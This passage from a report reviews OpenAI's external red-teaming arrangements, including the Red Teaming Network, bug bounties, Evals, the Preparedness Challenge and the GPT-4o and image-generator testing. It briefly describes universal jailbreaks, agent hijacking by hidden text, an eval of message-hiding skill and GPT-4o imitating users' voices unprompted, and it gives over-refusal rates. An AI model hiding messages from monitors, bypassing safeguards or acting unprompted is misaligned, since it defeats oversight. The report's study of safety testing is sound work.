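| Further invitations | No known promise | No promise; OpenAI chooses members for each project |
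| Route for serious concerns | None known | None stated |

### What the Network improved

The open call most directly addressed narrow recruitment. OpenAI could now consider a Kenyan lawyer or an Iranian linguist whom its staff didn't already know, and speaking a second language counted in an applicant's favour. Applicants still had to hear about the call and have spare time, so the pool was unlikely to resemble the public. But it could include people whom a search of published research on AI risks would miss.

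OpenAI also promised to pay every member who took part in a project, whereas Labenz had tested GPT-4 for two months without anyone mentioning money. It is unclear whether the rate was higher or lower than the $100 an hour that most of Murgia's interviewees received.

A minimum of five hours a year allowed a practising nurse or teacher to join. It may also have been too little, since someone new to language models could easily spend most of that time learning to use one. Contact between members might help if the more skilled ones shared their methods.

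The rule against conflicts of interest is harder to assess because OpenAI did not define the term. Depending on how strictly it is read, the rule could exclude almost nobody, or it could exclude anyone whose company uses OpenAI's models, as Labenz's did, and many AI researchers who could benefit from an early look. Those people are often the most skilled testers.

### What stayed the same

OpenAI warned in the main announcement that Network projects were "often" subject to NDAs or might remain confidential indefinitely. In its answers to applicants' questions, it wrote that work in the Network took place under an NDA, so an applicant could reasonably expect to sign one. Several GPT-4 testers gave interviews within weeks of the model's release, so indefinite confidentiality would be stricter than what they experienced.

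The freedom to publish other research matters to academics, who could hardly join if membership restricted their normal work. It does not help members who want to publish their test findings. OpenAI noted that it had often published findings in system cards and blog posts, but OpenAI had chosen which ones to include.

OpenAI also kept control of who tested what. It said it would pick members who suited each project and would emphasise new perspectives in later ones. Rotation brings in testers who notice different things and lets more people share the benefits of early access. But it also means that a member who criticises a model and then hears nothing for a year can't know whether the criticism was the reason, so members have more to lose by being blunt than testers in a one-off exercise.

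OpenAI also did not tell applicants whom to contact if they thought the testing team was ignoring a serious danger. This is the most surprising omission, given that OpenAI had removed Labenz less than a year earlier after he took such a worry to a board member. OpenAI may have given members a contact privately, but then it would have lost nothing by saying so in the announcement.

OpenAI called the Network a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". That description is fair, because OpenAI picks the Network's testers, commissions their work and receives the results. However, the July commitments included red teaming with independent experts but did not require an audit, so OpenAI could have met the red teaming commitment with the Network alone.

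### Other ways in during 2023

People outside the Network had several other ways to report faults or study OpenAI's models, but each excluded something important.

On 11 April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty program that offered people $200 to $20,000 for finding security flaws. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that by the next day more than 500 people had signed up and found 14 vulnerabilities. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, although one person had received $6,500. Participants had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team released them, and OpenAI promised to credit people whose reports led to a change.

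The bounty excluded most of what red-teamers look for. A flaw that exposed customers' payment details could earn money, but a prompt that made ChatGPT explain how to build a weapon could not, unless it also affected security. In the programme's rules, quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and directed people to a separate form. This reasoning has some merit, since a company can patch a faulty login page in a day, while a jailbreak may work again when reworded. But the rule meant that the bounty paid nothing to a member of the public who found a dangerous jailbreak, although OpenAI had paid the GPT-4 experts for similar discoveries.

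The exclusion also fits poorly with the July commitments, in which companies promised bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors". Companies could instead include AI systems in an existing bug bounty. In its October statement, OpenAI cited its April programme, which arguably satisfied the wording but did not reward reports of unsafe answers.

Researchers could apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program for credits to use the company's products in work on responsible deployment and reducing risks. The program did not offer unreleased models, so the credits would have let a researcher study GPT-4 after its release, but not influence the version that the public first received.

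*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that AI companies could repeat the behaviour of social media platforms, which avoided bad headlines and lawsuits at the public's expense by limiting researchers' access. Credits reduce the cost of research, but the company awarding them still decides which projects to support. OpenAI's arrangements were also closely connected, since its notice for a March 2024 talk, *Red Teaming AI Systems*, describes one person, Lama Ahmad, as the leader of the Researcher Access Program, the red teaming efforts and the work on outside audits.

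Anyone could write a test for OpenAI's models with Evals, a public collection of templates and sample methods that the company released with GPT-4. In one sample, a model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. In a second, it tries to persuade another model to donate money. A third measures how well a model can compress and restore messages, which could help it hide them. This test probably grew out of the GPT-4 testers' work on encoded text. OpenAI welcomed contributions but mentioned no payment. Evals gave outsiders the most freedom to choose their own questions, but no early access to models.

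In the autumn OpenAI ran the Preparedness Challenge, which asked for ideas about how someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe. According to the entry form, *Preparedness Challenge*, entrants had to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to OpenAI's speech, image and vision models. They did not receive this access, and submitted short written answers and a paper of up to three pages by 31 December 2023.

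OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries, or $250,000 in total. This was more than the high estimate for the fees of 50 GPT-4 experts, but the winners could spend the credits only on OpenAI's services. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* reports hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. The winning ideas included causing a financial crisis, interfering with patients' medicine and disrupting flights by radio. About 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, such as online radicalisation or political influence.

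The challenge credited its named winners with specific ideas, which the GPT-4 card had rarely done for testers. It was also openly a way to recruit for OpenAI's new Preparedness team. The best entries included proofs of concept, but the others described only imagined threats, which could at most help OpenAI decide where to look for faults.

### Arrangements at other companies

It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta kept a standing list of individual experts like OpenAI's, but they had other continuing arrangements. Anthropic, for example, hired Gryphon Scientific more than once, so it could use a team of biosecurity specialists without recruiting each one. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches red teaming network to root out AI risks* reported that Microsoft used independent teams to look for weaknesses in models such as GPT-4 before deployment, but did not say whether these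 teams came from outside the company.

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published a paper on red teaming at the same time. A shared fund can support testers who don't want to depend on one developer, though it still depends on the industry's money.

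### The testers of GPT-4o

The Network's first large project was probably testing GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Between early March and late June 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages.

Many of these testers almost certainly came from the Network, though how many is unknown. OpenAI did not name the Network in its main description of them, but it listed the same 26 fields of expertise, in the same order, as the Network's open call. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also describes the Network and then gives GPT-4o as an example of how the company uses red teaming.

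The testing had four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. That adds up to 170, so some testers probably took part more than once. Only the first ten worked on the earliest versions. The larger groups started after OpenAI had added safeguards, and the last group used the model through the iPhone app, much as a customer would. OpenAI used many more testers than it had for GPT-4, but most of the additional testers worked in the later phases.

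The range of languages was a clear improvement on GPT-4, whose safety measures OpenAI had designed and tested mainly in English. Language coverage matters especially for a model that listens and talks. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI built a classifier that stops the conversation when the model's voice changes. The classifier caught every meaningful change in OpenAI's tests, but it could interrupt harmless conversations, particularly in languages other than English.

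### The Network and Scale AI

By the end of 2024, OpenAI treated the Network as an established part of its testing. In December it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, so that they could build their own evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists the Network among the existing arrangements and says the new programme will not replace formal red teaming. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* called the Network "extensive" and said it included research institutions and civil society organisations as well as individuals.

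The clearest record of the Network's work dates from March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the testers came from the Network and from Scale AI, a company that supplies human workers to AI developers. OpenAI's staff tested the system first and used the results to choose priority subjects for the outside testers to explore. The outside testers could develop their own ways around the safeguards.

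OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test to measure the effect of each safeguard. With only the filters on requests and finished images, the system produced forbidden output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chatbot could also refuse requests, forbidden output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals, which a count of successful attacks would not have shown, rose to 14.4%.

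OpenAI did not say how many testers came from each source or whether they all had the same terms. Network members had agreements with OpenAI, while Scale AI may have recruited and paid its own people. OpenAI also ran the test on thousands of AI-written conversations and got similar results, which it took as a sign that its safeguards worked consistently. The result suggests that AI could do some of the repetitive work once people had shown what to look for.

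### The Network's role by 2026

OpenAI has since divided much of the work that the GPT-4 experts did. In November 2025 it distinguished red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists judge what a model can do. For GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version that answered any request, however harmful. They then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. White and others had done similar work on GPT-4, but it was called red teaming.

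The Network is much less visible in OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 releases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes automated tests and one bioweapons expert's judgement but does not mention the Network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red teaming in cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. For its successor, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and outside testers, and also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, single inputs that defeat a model's safeguards on many questions. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI built to find vulnerabilities.

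Automation is a plausible reason for calling on a general pool less often. A program can try far more attacks than a hundred people can, so human time is most valuable where a mistake could be catastrophic or only a specialist can judge the answer. But a search for known kinds of harm is less likely to find something like the condescending tone that Boru Gollo noticed in GPT-4.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) also widened its bounties to cover safety problems, including attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent. The public programme still excluded jailbreaks, but OpenAI said it occasionally ran private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes one such campaign, which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biological safety questions. Testers could earn far more than most GPT-4 experts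 had, but they might earn nothing if they failed.

OpenAI invited "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" to that campaign and also considered new applicants. The list was also a standing pool, but for one subject, and it is unclear whether the people on it belonged to the Network. Applications to the Network were still closed in November 2026, almost three years after the deadline. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many members the Network has or how many it has called on.
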